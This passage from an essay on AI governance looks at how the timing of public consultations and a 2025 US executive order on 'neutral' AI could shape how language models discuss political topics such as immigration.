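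Anthropic has since surveyed far more people than any of these projects did. It asked 80,508 people in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI, according to the blog post *Anthropic Survey Finds 81% of Respondents Think AI is Creating Value* (2026). The results are useful, but knowing that someone hopes for more free time doesn't help a developer decide how a chatbot should discuss asylum.

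None of these exercises combined repeated questions with a discussion like the one in Dallas, probably because such events are slow and expensive. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether an online, AI-assisted moderator could produce some of the same effects. If it works, a developer could afford to hold discussions at several points in the political calendar. But critics might reasonably object to an AI company's own software moderating a debate about how its models should behave.

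### Who chooses the date

An organisation that can choose when to consult the public can influence the answer, even with neutral questions and a representative sample. Suppose a developer wants public support for putting border security first in answers about immigration. June 2024 would have been a much better time to ask than June 2025, when far fewer Americans wanted less immigration. The developer could have run an honest survey in either month and presented the result as public opinion.

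The advantage can be large even when opinion has no long-term trend. Suppose support for a rule averages 46%, and monthly period effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points. A developer who surveyed people in 12 independent months and published only the highest result would find about 54% on average, enough to claim a majority. With four months to choose from, the figure would be about 51%.

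A developer wouldn't need to run 12 surveys, because public polls already show which way opinion is moving. It could wait for a favorable moment and survey people once. A new government could likewise consult people in its first weeks, while they are still reacting to its predecessor's policies, and avoid asking again after its own policies have taken effect.

Postponing a decision can work in a similar way. OpenAI gave sensible reasons for not adopting every proposal immediately, including the risk that looser rules would allow large-scale political manipulation. But any company that can postpone a proposal it dislikes can also wait for a consultation that produces a different one. There is no evidence that OpenAI or the other organisations chose their dates or delayed decisions for political reasons.

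A developer could reduce suspicion by announcing the dates and core questions a year ahead, publishing the results of every round, and explaining in advance how they would affect the model. Asking every other month, as Global Dialogues does, makes it hard to pick a convenient date. But the organisers still choose each round's topic, and asking about immigration only when it dominates the news would bring the problem back.

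### A neutrality standard that came with a new government

Governments can also influence models by deciding what counts as neutral. On 23 July 2025, six months after returning to office, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

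The order applies to government purchases, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. It still gives companies a financial reason to comply, because contracts must include the neutrality requirement and a company that fails to fix a violation may have to pay for removing its model.

The requirement remains in force and now affects individual contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Defense Department called compliance mandatory in a memo of 20 October 2026 and provided sample contract language that departments can adapt.

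The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, has also written a contract clause for AI. Large technology companies objected to parts of a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause was set to take effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

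The order's general wording could suit a government of either party, but its only named example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A later president could keep the sentence about neutrality and replace the example with something the other party dislikes. The government might then consider the same model biased after previously considering it neutral. If developers told raters to follow the official standard, the political calendar would affect their data through those instructions, even if the raters' own opinions stayed the same.

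Because the rule applies to political judgments built in "intentionally", a developer may not have broken it if a model leans to one side because its raters worked during a heated campaign. Correcting that lean, however, is a deliberate decision about what a neutral answer looks like, and a hostile official could call it ideological. The order lets companies show that they are open about such judgments by disclosing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications, evaluations or other relevant documentation. It doesn't specifically call for disclosing when raters judged the answers.
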